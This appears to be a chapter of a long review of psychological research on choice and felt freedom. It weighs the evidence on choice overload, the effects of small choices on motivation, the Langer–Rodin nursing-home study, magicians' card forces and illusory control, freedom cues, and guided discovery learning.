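The Gallup World Poll asks people in well over a hundred countries whether they are satisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives, and asks them to rate their lives from 0 to 10. The *World Happiness Report* compares the national averages. After adjusting for income, health, social support, generosity and perceived corruption, its 2023 edition estimated that life ratings would be about 1.3 points higher in a country where everyone was satisfied with their freedom than in one where nobody was. No two countries differ that much in satisfaction with freedom, but a gap of 20 percentage points would go with a difference of about a quarter of a point in life ratings.

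Ronald Inglehart and colleagues (2008) found that happiness rose between 1981 and 2007 in 45 of the 52 countries with enough data in the World Values Survey and related surveys. It tended to rise more where people had come to feel that they had more free choice and control over their lives.

These correlations fit the view that feeling free makes people happier, but they can't establish it. Cheerful people may be more likely to say they are satisfied with everything, including their freedom. Countries where people feel free also tend to have working courts and safe streets, and statistical adjustments never capture all such differences. Even if feeling free does make people happier, that feeling may depend on more than how many options they have. A woman whose family lets her marry whom she likes may feel freer than one who has far more products to choose from but whose marriage is arranged.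 We therefore can't learn from national averages whether more options would make anybody happier, or whether people would be as happy with a false feeling of freedom.

### Wanting fewer options or wanting someone else to choose

A shopper who buys more readily from a table of six jams than from a larger one seems to prefer a shorter list. This doesn't show that she wants the shop to choose her jam, or even to stop selling the others. People can want fewer options for several reasons, and some of those reasons can be addressed without removing any options.

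Cassie Mogilner and colleagues found in 2008 that a larger assortment reduced satisfaction only when nobody had sorted the options into categories. A diner can cope with sixty dishes if the menu lists fish and meat on separate pages, because she can skip the pages she doesn't want. The order of decisions matters too. In a 2008 study by Gao and Simonson, people choosing from the same assortment of jelly beans suffered from overload when they picked a flavour before deciding whether to buy, but not when they decided to buy first.

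Yeung and colleagues came closest to testing whether people want someone else to choose for them. Participants offered a single exercise did not have to compare options and could decline, but they were the least likely to practise. The researchers also chose the exercises on the longer lists, so participants accepted a choice within limits set by someone else but responded worse when those limits left only one option.

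The standard choice overload experiment gives people either a short list or a long one and doesn't let them shorten the long one themselves. To test whether it matters who shortens the list, researchers could show everyone 24 jams and let them narrow these to six by either setting a filter themselves or accepting the shop's selection. If people dislike only the work of comparing, they should be happy with the shop's selection as long as the jams are as good. If they also want to control which options they see, more of them should use the filter, even though it takes more effort.

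## Small choices within tasks set by someone else

A child in an arithmetic lesson has to do arithmetic, but her teacher can still let her choose small things, such as which pen to use. Psychologists have run dozens of experiments in which they set the task and let participants choose some part of it, often a trivial one. These experiments are the most direct evidence on whether people can be satisfied with a choice within limits set by someone else. On the whole, such choices make people enjoy a task more, but they don't seem to help them learn much more from it.

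In 1996, Diana Cordova and Mark Lepper gave elementary school children computer activities that taught the order of operations, such as multiplying before adding. One group got only the arithmetic. The others got the same arithmetic inside a fantasy game. Half of these children could choose features of the game that didn't affect the arithmetic, such as the player's icon and the names of the player and her opponents. The computer chose these features for the other half.

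Among the 56 children who played the fantasy versions of the game, those who made choices enjoyed it more, by 0.76 standard deviations on one measure and 0.93 on another, and were keener to play again. They also scored 0.41 standard deviations higher on a later maths test. *The Effects of Choice on Intrinsic Motivation and Related Outcomes* (Patall, Cooper and Robinson, 2008) reports these figures. With so few children, the margin of error is about half a standard deviation either way, so the gain in enjoyment is much more certain than the gain in learning.

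### The average effect of choice

Patall and colleagues combined 41 experiments from the United States and Canada. Typically, some participants choose a task or part of one, while a control group has no choice. Afterwards the experimenter makes an excuse to leave the room and secretly times how long each participant continues the task when free to do something else. This measures intrinsic motivation, the desire to do something for its own sake. Other experiments ask people how interesting or enjoyable the task was.

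The table shows the average effects in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean that people with a choice did better.

| Outcome | Groups of participants | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling competent | 8 | 0.59 | 0.34 to 0.84 |
| Intrinsic motivation | 46 | 0.36 | 0.27 to 0.46 |
| Performance during the task | 13 | 0.36 | 0.09 to 0.63 |
| Effort | 13 | 0.28 | 0.01 to 0.56 |
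| Learning, usually tested afterwards | 14 | 0.10 | −0.02 to 0.21 |

An effect of 0.36 means that the average person with a choice was more motivated than about 64% of the people without one. The true effect is probably smaller, because published experiments averaged 0.46 and unpublished ones, mostly dissertations, averaged 0.26. When Patall and colleagues corrected for results that seemed to be missing, the overall effect fell to between 0.21 and 0.24. Choice probably does increase motivation, though, because even the unpublished experiments, which journals had not selected for exciting results, had an average effect clearly above zero.

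Some of the gap might come from disappointment in the control group rather than pleasure among the choosers. In several experiments, control participants knew that they were being denied a choice, and some had even stated a preference that the experimenter then ignored. Patall and colleagues ran each analysis twice, once assuming that experiments differ only in who happened to take part and once allowing for other differences. With the first method, they found a larger effect of choice when the control group had been openly denied one (0.43) than when it had simply been assigned an option (0.28). With the second, more cautious method, which I use for the other averages here, they found no difference.

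### Why trivial choices seem to work best

Choices that made no difference to what participants could learn had the largest average effect on motivation of any type of choice, at 0.61. The average effect was 0.33 for choices that mattered to the lesson, such as which foreign colour words to learn, and 0.20 for choices between activities. Making two to four choices had a larger effect (0.63) than making one choice (0.23) or five or more (0.45).

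According to self-determination theory, choice motivates people because it lets them act on their own values. If so, choosing what to learn should motivate them more than choosing an icon. Patall and colleagues suggest a compromise with ego depletion, the theory that every act of choice or self-control uses up a limited supply of mental energy. In their account, any choice gives some feeling of autonomy, and a trivial one uses the least energy. Ego depletion has since lost much of its support. In 2016, 23 laboratories ran a standard test of it and found an effect close to zero. Choosing can still be tiring without any such supply, but low effort can't be the whole explanation. An effortless choice with no benefit would leave motivation unchanged, so choosing an icon must benefit the child in some way.

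Patall and colleagues also suggest that participants may not find these choices trivial. A child who names her character may be expressing who she is, even if the name has nothing to do with arithmetic.

It isn't certain, though, that trivial choices are better. The 0.61 comes from only eight groups of participants, three of them from studies Lepper co-wrote, and under the more cautious method, the differences between types of choice could be due to chance. Also, when people chose between activities, experimenters often steered them towards one so that everybody would do the same thing. In one case, they told participants that the choice was theirs, but that few people had picked a comedy tape and it would be really helpful if they did. Experiments with steering or lopsided options averaged 0.20, while those that gave each control participant whatever a chooser had picked averaged 0.51. The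 effect of choosing an activity may therefore look weak because people often had little real choice.

An experiment by Reeve, Nix and Hamm (2003) suggests instead that people can be pleased with a small choice and still get more from a larger one. Participants who chose between versions of a task were only slightly more motivated than the control group, by 0.19. Those who could also choose how they worked, such as their pace, were more motivated by 1.04. Each comparison involved just 44 people, but both comparisons came from the same experiment, so differences between laboratories can't explain the result.

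### Getting what one likes

People who choose tend to get things they like, and according to the results hypothesis, that is all they care about. Giving a control participant the icon that another child picked doesn't separate choosing from getting something they like, because the icon is the other child's favourite and may not be the participant's.

The same problem affects a recent experiment on reading. Bains, Spaulding and colleagues (2026), in *Providing choice enhances reading motivation*, showed 49 young adults pairs of book covers from the same genre. Participants picked a book in half of the 32 rounds, and the computer picked one in the other half. They then had 30 seconds to read a short extract. They rated their enjoyment at 5.31 out of 9 when they had chosen and 5.04 when they had not, and said they would pay £8.55 for the book rather than £7.99. In a second experiment, people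 chose a genre instead of a book, and choice again increased both their enjoyment and the amount they would pay.

The computer ignored the reader's tastes when it picked a book. Readers can learn something about a book even from its cover, so some of this small gain could come from their choosing books that suited them better. Bains and colleagues also told participants at the start of each round whether they would have a choice, and participants who guessed the purpose of the experiment might have given their own picks higher ratings.

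Two experiments with music in Patall and colleagues' collection deal with the problem better. Participants rated a list of songs, and the experimenters told them that the music would reflect their own and other people's ratings. A control group heard the same music without rating anything. The raters enjoyed the activity more, by 0.98 standard deviations in an aerobics study of 34 people and by 0.44 in the other study, of 60 people. The songs may have suited the raters slightly better, but that is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the first. The results favour the experience hypothesis, although both experiments were small.

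### When a trusted person chooses

Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (1999) found that some children were more motivated when somebody else chose for them. In their first experiment, children solved anagrams from one of six categories, such as animals or food. Some chose the category themselves. The experimenter told others that she had chosen it, and the rest that their mothers had. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more time children spent on anagrams afterwards if they had chosen for themselves.

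| Compared with | White American children | Asian American children |
|---|---|---|
| The experimenter's choice | 2.58 | 1.15 |
| Their mother's choice | 2.74 | −1.06 |

Asian American children spent more time on the anagrams when they chose the category themselves than when a stranger chose it, but less than when they thought their mother had chosen it. If we combine the two comparisons, choice seems to have had almost no effect on them (0.01), because two large effects in opposite directions cancel out. The children didn't work longer for their mothers because the categories were better, since the experimenters matched the categories across the groups.

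A second experiment, with four incidental choices, found the same pattern. Asian American children enjoyed the task 1.42 standard deviations more when they made the choices themselves than when someone unimportant to them did, but 1.07 standard deviations less than when someone they trusted did. They also learned 0.66 standard deviations less when they chose than when the trusted person did.

These effects are suspiciously large. Several of the effects for white children are bigger than the average difference in height between men and women, which is roughly two standard deviations. Patall and colleagues treated the most extreme effects as outliers and replaced them with the next highest value in the collection. For intrinsic motivation, for example, they cut effects of 2.52 and 3.37 to 1.56. The first experiment had only 105 children in six groups. The finding that two to four choices work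 best is based on twelve groups, four of which came from Iyengar and Lepper's experiments.

Bao (2005) only partly replicated the findings with Chinese students. The students were more likely to do a word search if their mother or teacher had chosen it. But students who weren't close to their mothers or teachers said they were more motivated when they chose for themselves, while those who were close to their mothers gained nothing from choosing. So the child's relationship with the person choosing may matter more than nationality. Patall and colleagues can't settle this, because they left out experiments from outside North America, and few of the experiments they included reported results by ethnicity.

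Attitudes to choice also seem to vary by social class. In American experiments by Alana Snibbe and Hazel Markus (2005), college graduates liked a pen less when the experimenter overrode their choice, whereas people with only a high-school education liked it about as much either way.

In self-determination theory, a child who adopts her mother's choice as her own is acting autonomously, so the theory can explain why she is happy with it. The freedom hypothesis has more trouble explaining this, because she had fewer options and someone else decided for her. But these children didn't accept just anyone's decision, and nobody asked whether they would have wanted the power to overrule their mothers.

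### Enjoying practice without learning more

Researchers have tested for years whether people learn physical skills better when they control part of their practice. In an early experiment, people threw tennis balls at a target with their weaker hand, and some could ask for video feedback whenever they wanted. Later experiments offered incidental choices, such as the colour of the golf balls or which painting to hang on the wall. Each learner with a choice was paired with one who practised under the same conditions but had no choice, and both took a test at least a day later.

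McKay, Yantha and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-analytic findings of the self-controlled motor learning literature*, combined 52 results from 2,061 people. The simple average was a benefit of 0.44 standard deviations, but only the published studies showed any benefit. When McKay and colleagues corrected the average using a model that estimates how much more likely significant results are to be published, the benefit fell to 0.107 (95% confidence interval 0.047 to 0.18). Other corrections gave estimates between −0.11 and 0.26, and McKay and colleagues concluded that the benefit is small and can't currently be distinguished from zero.

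This is close to the 0.10 that Patall and colleagues found for learning. It also suggests that the other figures in their table could shrink with a stronger correction for missing studies. Their result for motivation is more reliable than the one for motor learning, because it also appeared in unpublished work.

Where choice does help people learn, it may do so by giving them useful information. Carter and Ste-Marie (2017) let some learners decide when to get feedback on their performance, and let others choose the colour of an arm wrap and a video game to play after the test. The first group learned more. In another experiment, choosing when to get feedback helped only if learners could decide after an attempt, when they had some idea of whether they needed it. If this explanation is right, trivial choices may make a lesson more pleasant, but only relevant choices can improve learning. However,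 both experiments belong to the literature that McKay and colleagues found unreliable.

People can also feel more autonomous without performing any better. *Autonomy-supportive instructional language does not enhance skill acquisition compared to controlling instructional language* (St. Germain, McKay and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 156 students learned to stack cups as fast as possible. Half heard recorded instructions that asked whether they might like to try the task and told them to begin when they wished. The other half heard instructions to "do what I tell you to do". The first group felt more autonomous, but they stacked no faster during practice or the next day. They also didn't feel more competent or enjoy the task more.

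Both groups did the same task, so the experiment tested wording rather than choice. St. Germain and colleagues designed it to detect an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations, so it can't rule out smaller ones. Still, the result counts against the idea that feeling autonomous is enough to motivate people more. Choosing an icon may work for some other reason, perhaps because it is fun.

### Choice and health

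The best-known claim about small choices is that they help old people live longer. *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (Langer and Rodin, 1976) describes an experiment in a nursing home. The administrator told residents on one floor that they were responsible for themselves, let them make choices, and gave them each a plant to look after. She told residents on another floor that the staff were responsible for them, and the staff made the decisions and watered the plants. The first group became more alert and active and had a greater sense of well-being.

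The experiment is weaker evidence than it looks that small choices greatly benefit people living in an institution run by others. It changed several things at once, so the plant or the speech about responsibility could have made the difference. According to the World Database of Happiness's entry *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, the researchers assigned the treatments by floor. If one floor had kinder nurses that year, its residents might have done better anyway. The entry also reports that the study had 45 respondents after 51% of the sample gave no response.

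A follow-up 18 months later reported that fewer residents had died in the group given more responsibility. A year after that, the researchers published a correction that changed the test statistic for mortality from 3.14 to 1.73, as Hall recounts in *Hotels and houseplants*. If the treatment did nothing, a difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time, rather than the 0.2% implied by the original statistic. A small study can miss a real effect, so Hall goes too far in concluding that there was no true effect on mortality. But the uncertainty is greater than 8% suggests, because that calculation ignores any differences between the two floors.

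Few people seem to know about the correction. The psychologist James Coyne complains that introductory textbooks still cover the study uncritically. He also points out that other scholarly works had cited the study 848 times and the correction only six times, according to the McKnight's article *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?*

Much better evidence comes from a review of 44 randomised trials with 46,729 adults. The trials compared health and other programmes with and without a choice, for example between group and individual sessions, or between therapy and drugs. People with a choice were 32% less likely to drop out, so if 20 in 100 people would normally leave a programme, about 14 would leave when they had a choice. They were also 15% more likely to stick to the treatment, but they were only slightly more satisfied, by 0.13 standard deviations,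 and their mood was no better.

The effects on behaviour were mixed. People with a choice were 22% more likely to do things such as attend a screening test, but choice made almost no difference to measures such as weight loss and steps walked. The reviewers rated most of this evidence as low or very low quality.

These choices mattered, and the benefits may come largely from matching people with options that suit them. Someone who would refuse one kind of cancer test may accept another, so offering both will raise attendance even if nobody enjoys choosing. In one of the 44 trials, researchers gave a group the treatment they preferred but told them it had been assigned at random, which could help separate the effect of the match from the effect of choosing. If the benefit comes only from the match, people in such a group should stay in treatment as often as those who know they chose. If they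 leave more often, choosing itself must account for some of the benefit.

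## Feeling free when the result is fixed in advance

Magicians have many ways to make a spectator believe she chose a card that they had picked in advance. Psychologists have borrowed these tricks to study illusory control, the belief that one's choice affects an outcome when it does not. They have found this belief easy to produce, but there is much less evidence that it benefits people.

### The magician's choice

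A magician lays four cards face down in a row and wants the spectator to end up with the third card from her left. He asks her to touch any two. If the third card is one of them, he keeps those two and removes the rest. If it isn't, he removes the two she touched. Either way, the third card and one other remain. He then asks her to touch one of them, and keeps or removes it so that the third card is left. The table shows four possible sequences.

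| She first touches | He then | She next touches | He then | Card left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | keeps them | 3 | keeps it | 3 |
| 3 and 4 | keeps them | 4 | removes it | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | removes them | 3 | keeps it | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | removes them | 4 | removes it | 3 |

She can touch any of six pairs of cards and then either remaining card, so there are 12 paths, and all of them end at the third card. Her control over the result, measured by mutual information, is zero. The trick depends on the word "touch". If the magician asked her to "choose" two cards, she would expect to keep them. Touching a card could mean keeping it or getting rid of it, and he decides which only after seeing what she touches.

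For *The Magician's Choice* (2021), Pailhès, Kumari and Kuhn performed this trick for 101 people recruited on a London university campus, always leaving the three of diamonds. Before looking at the card, participants rated how free they had felt to touch the cards they wanted, and how much impact their choices had had on the card they ended up with. Felt freedom averaged 80.3 out of 100, and felt control over the final card averaged 53.1. The feeling of freedom wasn't an illusion, because participants could touch any card they liked, but their choices had no impact on the final card, so the correct rating for control was 0.

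Participants typically explained the lower figure by saying that with only four cards on the table, they could never have got any of the other 48. They had noticed that someone had narrowed their options, but not that he had also made the choice for them. When the experimenter revealed a written prediction of the card, most were surprised and others checked whether the remaining cards were all the same, but nobody worked out the method.

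People's sense of control did not clearly depend on whether the magician treated both touches the same way or kept the cards after one touch and removed the card after the other. Pailhès and colleagues compare this to a well-known language illusion. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although they know it was Noah. In both cases, people don't check what happens because it is close enough to what they expect.

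In a second experiment, 50 people saw the trick three times in a row. Magicians avoid repeating a trick because the audience may spot how it works, but again nobody did. People felt less free over the three rounds, though their sense of control did not clearly fall. They may have felt less free because they sensed something was wrong but couldn't say what, or because they were getting bored.

### Holidays in Paris

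People seldom care which face-down card they get, so in their third experiment Pailhès and colleagues used slips of paper naming four holiday destinations (Sydney, Bali, Paris and Mykonos) and made sure everyone got Paris. They used the magician's choice with 40 of the 84 participants. They told the other 44 at the start that they would get Paris, then asked them to touch two slips and then one, as in the trick.

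People who saw the trick rated their impact on the destination at 61.8, compared with 44.3 for those who had been told. They also felt freer and agreed more that they had chosen the destination themselves. So the trick works even when people can see the options and may have a favourite.

But 44.3 is a very high rating from people whose touches did nothing and who had heard the result in advance. Eleven of the 44 had forgotten being told. They were very surprised by the prediction and agreed at least as strongly as people who had seen the trick that they had chosen Paris, though only one of them had touched Paris last. The rest of the group must still have given ratings well above zero, so we can't take a rating of 53 in the card experiments to mean that people felt about half in control. The 17.5-point gap between the two groups is a better measure of the trick's own effect.

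Participants who saw the trick were also less easily fooled than the averages suggest. They rated their agreement that they had chosen the destination at 74.7 out of 100 if the experimenter treated both their touches the same way, but at 44.9 if she treated the two touches differently. Part of this gap comes from people who touched Paris both times, probably because they wanted it. They may have been right that they would have chosen Paris, though the experimenter would have given it to them anyway. The gap could also mean that people pay more attention to what happens to their choice when they care about the options. The trick brought no clear benefit here, since people who saw it liked Paris no better than those who were told they would get it.

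### Influencing a decision and making it irrelevant

Magicians call any technique that makes a spectator end up with a particular card a force. Pailhès and Kuhn distinguish two kinds in *Mind control trick*. With a decision force, the magician influences which card the spectator picks, and she gets that card. With an outcome force, such as the magician's choice, the magician doesn't influence the spectator's decision, but her decision doesn't affect which card she gets. A waiter who praises the lamb is using a decision force. If he takes the diner's order but the kitchen sends lamb to every table, that is an outcome force. A software setting that isn't connected to anything is also an outcome force.

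In the position force, a simple decision force, a magician lays out four cards and asks the spectator to push one forward. Many people push the third from their left because it is the easiest to reach with the right hand. In *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions* (2020), Pailhès and Kuhn report that 52% of participants took that card, about twice as many as chance would predict. The force was less successful when the experimenter explicitly reminded people that they were making a decision. Such a reminder can help someone resist influence on her decision, but it would not help in the magician's choice, where she ends up with the same card however carefully she chooses.

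Shalom, de Sousa Serro and colleagues (2013), in *Choosing in Freedom or Forced to Choose*, tested two other decision forces on 31 people in a shopping mall. In one, a professional magician riffled through a deck and showed one card for slightly longer than the others while the spectator mentally chose a card. In the other, he spread the cards and timed his movements so that the card he wanted her to take reached her fingers just as she took one. The first force worked on 14 people and the second on 17. On a scale where 10 meant a completely free choice, the average rating was about 8.6 when a force had worked and 8.9 when it had failed, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

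People noticed more in the laboratory. Twenty people watched videos of a magician riffling through about 49 cards and chose one each time. They took the card shown longest on 20.8% of trials, compared with about 2% by chance, and felt somewhat less free when they chose a card he was forcing. If he showed a card for 120 to 200 milliseconds, they were more likely to choose it without feeling less free, but they tended to notice if he showed it for longer. Seven of the 20 could tell fairly well when a card's position or duration had swayed them, while five could hardly tell at all. So "blindness" to influence, the term Shalom and colleagues use, is too strong for many of these people.

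### When real choosers feel no more in control

None of these experiments shows how much control people would have felt if their choice had really determined the card. Pailhès and Kuhn (2020), in *The apparent action causation*, made that comparison using a trick called the criss-cross force. It works as follows:

1. The magician puts the card he wants on top of the deck.
2. The spectator lifts off as many cards as she likes and puts them down beside the rest.
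3. The magician places the rest of the deck crosswise on top of her pile.
4. After a short pause, he lifts off the upper pile and invites her to take "her" card from the top of the lower one. This is the card that was on top of the deck from the start.

If the magician stacks the piles the other way round, the same movements give a spectator the card she actually cut to. Pailhès and Kuhn did this for half of 60 participants and forced the card on the rest. Both groups felt about equally in control, with an average rating of 46.8 out of 100 overall, and only two of the 30 people in the forced group realised what had happened. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate difference between the groups.

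This result explains some of the middling ratings in the card tricks. People whose cut really did determine the card rated their control as low as those whose cut didn't, so sensing a manipulation can't be the only reason for the low ratings. Many pointed out that they couldn't see the card's face or that the experimenter had told them which card to take. A spectator who cuts to a face-down card affects the outcome, but she can't use her cut to get a card she wants. If control means being able to get what one wants, neither group had control in that sense.

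The trick also needed very little deception. Pailhès and Kuhn asked 91 magicians what made it work, and the magicians gave the highest ratings to the pause and to distracting the spectator during it. But the trick fooled people just as well when the experimenter left out both. Of the 90 people in that experiment, four understood that their cut had done nothing.

In experiments on choice blindness, researchers let people make a real choice and then secretly replace what they chose. Petter Johansson and colleagues (2005) asked people which of two women's faces they preferred, then handed them the photograph they had rejected. Most participants didn't notice the switch and, when asked to explain their choice, gave reasons for preferring the rejected face. Some of those reasons referred to features of that face, so they can't have been why the participants chose the other one. Other researchers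 have found similar effects with consumer products and political opinions.

People can also make the opposite mistake. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people rejected, with very high confidence, an outcome they had wanted when they reached it through the wrong action. People seem to judge whether they got what they chose partly by what they remember doing.

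People who show choice blindness don't notice when someone overrides their choice, but they might still mind if they found out. Someone who fails to notice that a shop has overcharged her hasn't agreed to pay more. The people comparing the two faces may also have cared little about the choice, since nothing depended on which one they preferred.

### Whether a false choice is worth anything

According to the experience hypothesis, people should value a choice that only feels real as much as a real one. The classic evidence that people value such choices is a 1975 study by the psychologist Ellen Langer. People who had picked their own lottery ticket wanted an average of $8.67 to give it up, while people she had assigned a ticket wanted $1.96. All the tickets were equally likely to win, so she concluded that choosing a ticket made people feel they had some control over the lottery.

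Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, point out other explanations for Langer's result. The tickets carried pictures of football players, letters or symbols, so people who chose may have picked a ticket they liked. They may also have expected to regret selling a ticket they had chosen if it won. And some people believe certain tickets are luckier, despite what the experimenter tells them. These people feel confident when they can choose the ticket they think is lucky, but most of them get a different one when tickets are assigned at random. The choosers will then be more confident on average, even though choosing didn't change what anyone believed.

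Klusowski and colleagues ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people to test whether choosing itself creates an illusion of control. In one, participants either picked a number from 1 to 6 or received one at random, then bet part of a 50-cent bonus on it. Both groups bet an average of 21 cents. In each of the first seven experiments, choosers felt no more likely to win than non-choosers. Choice appeared to have an effect in some later experiments, but they traced it to beliefs that people already held. Existing beliefs may also explain why Kool's participants thought they had better odds on gambles they had picked.

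*Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition* (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024) repeated the last of these experiments with 3,064 people. One of three boxes contained a dollar, and the experimenters told everybody that each box was equally likely to contain it. Of those who had picked a box, 22.0% still gave the boxes unequal odds, as did 22.2% of those who had been assigned one. People who believed in fate or horoscopes were more likely to give unequal odds.

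The experiment by Klusowski and colleagues that is most relevant to the diner involved chocolate. They showed 301 people four identical-looking chocolates and told them that the flavours might differ, although all four were plain dark chocolate. Some people chose one and others got one at random. Both groups expected to be about equally satisfied, and they were. After eating the chocolate, choosers rated their satisfaction at 7.11 out of 9 and the others at 7.00. The experiment could have missed a small benefit from choosing, but not one as large as many of the effects of choice on enjoyment.

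This is evidence against the idea that people enjoy choosing regardless of what the choice does. But the chocolates were covered and secretly identical, so the eaters, unlike a diner reading a menu, had nothing to base their choice on. Shoval and colleagues likewise found that people lost interest in choosing when they had to choose as randomly as possible. The children's choice of an icon for their arithmetic game was trivial and may look less important than choosing a chocolate, but they could pick an icon they liked, and they then got it.

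### Illusory control over effort

In the chocolate experiment, choosing took almost no effort. The four experiments in *Control and Effort Costs Influence the Motivational Consequences of Choice* tested illusory control in a task that took physical effort. Students played a computer game in which they shot at aliens with "blasters" that they charged by tapping a key quickly. Easy blasters took 11 to 20 taps and hard ones took 21 to 30. The two types had different colours, but nobody told the players what the colours meant.

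The game had three levels of control. With no choice, a player got a single blaster. With illusory control, she could pick between two blasters that looked slightly different but needed the same range of taps. With real control, she could pick between an easy blaster and a hard one. The experimenters measured how often players charged the blaster in time, and how much they liked each blaster before and after the game.

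The first experiment offered no choices. Its 36 players came to like the easy blasters more and the hard ones less, which confirmed that they disliked the extra effort. In the second, 34 players used only easy blasters, sometimes with an illusory choice and sometimes with none. They succeeded on 94.2% of the rounds with a choice and 95.0% of those without, and their liking for both sets of blasters fell equally. The third experiment mixed easy and hard blasters to give its 33 players a reason to want control, but illusory choices still made no difference.

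In the fourth experiment, another 33 players had a real choice between easy and hard in a quarter of the rounds. They did slightly better on rounds with an illusory choice than on rounds with none, succeeding 96.4% of the time compared with 94.7%, averaged across easy and hard rounds. In the third experiment, the gap had been only 0.2 percentage points. The researchers concluded that illusory control can motivate people if they sometimes have real control as well. Players used the same blasters for both kinds of choice, so they may not have been able to tell which choices were real.

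The idea is plausible, because a diner who usually gets what she orders has good reason to think that today's order matters too, and she may need several bad experiences to learn otherwise. But the evidence for it is weak. When the researchers compared all three levels of control, they found no significant differences in success. The benefit appeared only when they left out the rounds with a real choice, and even then players didn't come to like the blasters they could choose any more than the others. Players also succeeded so often that there was little room for improvement.

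The researchers never asked players how much control they felt. Players in the second and third experiments may have seen that the two blasters were equivalent, and so had no illusion of control to benefit from. Pailhès and colleagues showed that people felt some control, but the only benefit they looked for was greater liking for Paris. So neither set of experiments shows that an illusion of control motivates people as much as real control would.

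### Reminding people that they are free

Someone who wants people to feel freer can also change the wording of a choice without changing the options. Fasolo, Misuraca and Reutskaja (2023), in *Choose as Much as You Wish*, call such messages freedom cues. They had an Italian basketball shop put up posters in alternate weeks, over four weeks, telling customers to choose any products they wanted. Customers rated their satisfaction with their purchases at 6.87 out of 7 in weeks with posters and 6.72 in weeks without. Only 148 customers answered, and different people may have come in different weeks.

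A larger experiment avoided that problem by randomly assigning the message each person saw. The 669 participants, all British and aged 40 to 59, shopped online for reusable face masks from the same assortment of 30. Some were told "Choose as many masks as you wish", and others were told to choose as they would in a real shop. The table shows average ratings out of 9.

| Rating | Told to choose as in a real shop | Told to choose as many as they wished |
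|---|---|---|
| Freedom while choosing | 8.10 | 8.32 |
| Satisfaction while choosing | 7.45 | 7.76 |
| Enjoyment of shopping | 6.53 | 7.15 |

Both groups could buy as many masks as they liked, and the instructions told both that they could buy several of each. They bought similar numbers. Fasolo and colleagues estimate that feeling freer accounted for about 74% of the gain in satisfaction. This estimate is shaky because people rated freedom and satisfaction in the same questionnaire, and a good mood might have raised both ratings. The two messages also appeared in different fonts, and the comparison message, which told people to shop as usual, was rather bland.

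In a better-known phrase from research on persuasion, a stranger asking for change for the bus adds that the other person is free to accept or refuse. Fillon, Souchet and colleagues (2023), in *The Effectiveness of the "But-you-are-free" technique*, combined 52 experiments with 19,528 people and found that the phrase made people more likely to agree, by an average of 0.44 standard deviations. If that were right, a few words would have about as much influence as the average nudge was once thought to have.

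It probably isn't right. The published experiments scored 9.77% on the R-index, a measure of how likely significant results are to hold up when someone repeats the study. Fillon and colleagues estimated that only 6% of studies of the technique would produce a significant result, while about 5% would do so by chance if the phrase had no effect. In the seven studies they judged to be at low risk of bias, the average effect was 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.40. The phrase may help a little, but this literature can't establish that it does.

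These messages also differ from the magician's choice because the freedom they described was real. Shoppers could buy as many masks as they wanted, and people could refuse to hand over their change. If a freedom cue makes shopping more pleasant, it may do so by drawing attention to a freedom people had overlooked. That gives a company no reason to expect the same benefit from falsely telling customers they are free, at least once they try to use that freedom.

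### Finding out

A false choice can separate the three hypotheses only once people learn the truth. Only the freedom hypothesis predicts that they will then feel wronged even if they like what they got. The criss-cross force provides a little evidence about how people react. In the last experiment, Pailhès and Kuhn numbered the backs of the cards, so anyone who looked could see that the spectator was taking the original top card. Even so, only 5 of the 30 people who saw the full trick realised that their cut had done nothing, compared with 14 of another 30 who saw a simpler version without the crossed piles.

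The people who understood the trick felt less control over the card than those who didn't, but there was no clear difference in how free the two groups had felt to cut the deck. Both answers are accurate, because they could cut wherever they liked but the cut didn't affect the card. This suggests that a person who finds out she had a false choice still thinks she was free to act, but concludes that her action didn't affect the result. However, only 19 people understood the trick, and some of them may have worked it out because they already felt they had little control.

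Pailhès and Kuhn asked people how free and in control they had felt, but not whether they felt wronged or would want a real choice next time. In the magician's choice experiments, participants gave all their ratings before the experimenter explained the trick. The most useful people to ask after the explanation would be those who had wanted Paris and got it. If they still objected, it would be hard to explain their objection by the result or by how the choice had felt at the time.

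Even their answers might be weak evidence about people outside a magic show. The participants had agreed to take part in a study of decision-making and magic tricks, so they had some reason to expect a trick, and nobody was actually going on holiday. A patient who learns that her doctor chose a treatment before asking what she wanted has not agreed to anything like that study.

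## Guided exploration in learning, play and games

In guided exploration, a designer fixes the space, the goals or the feedback, and a person moves freely within those limits. For example, a computer game player knows that a designer hid the treasure and decided which doors open, so she accepts other people's limits more openly than a spectator at a magic show does. She may still enjoy exploring for an evening. The popularity of guided exploration might suggest that people want only choice within limits set by others.

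A designer can guide people's choices by deciding which options exist, what order they appear in, and what help people get. For example, a nursery teacher who wants children to learn about triangles can choose which shapes to put on the table, have the children sort the shapes before they draw any, and help by asking a child how many sides a shape has. Her question removes none of the child's options, although the child may treat it as an instruction.

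### Help with learning

To find out what makes a ball roll further, a child has to change one thing at a time, such as the slope of the ramp. She may not work this out just by playing with the ramp, because nothing shows her when she has changed two things at once.

Alfieri, Brooks and colleagues (2011), in *Does Discovery-Based Instruction Enhance Learning?*, combined experiments on discovery learning. In 108 studies, people who had to discover things without guidance or feedback learned less than people who received explicit teaching, by 0.38 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.50). In another 56 studies, people who got help with their discoveries learned more than people taught in other ways, by 0.30 standard deviations (0.15 to 0.44). Those other ways included discovery without help, which is a weak comparison. People who got help also learned more than people taught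 directly, but no more than people who studied worked examples, which are problems with the solutions written out.

Guidance or regular feedback at each stage helped learners most, with a benefit of 0.50, compared with 0.36 for having to explain the material. Learners who had to come up with their own rules or answers did slightly worse than the comparison groups.

The help consisted largely of feedback, hints and requests for explanations, and feedback doesn't have to limit what a learner can try. Alfieri and colleagues also didn't sort the experiments by how much learners could choose, so none of this shows that people learn more when they have fewer options.

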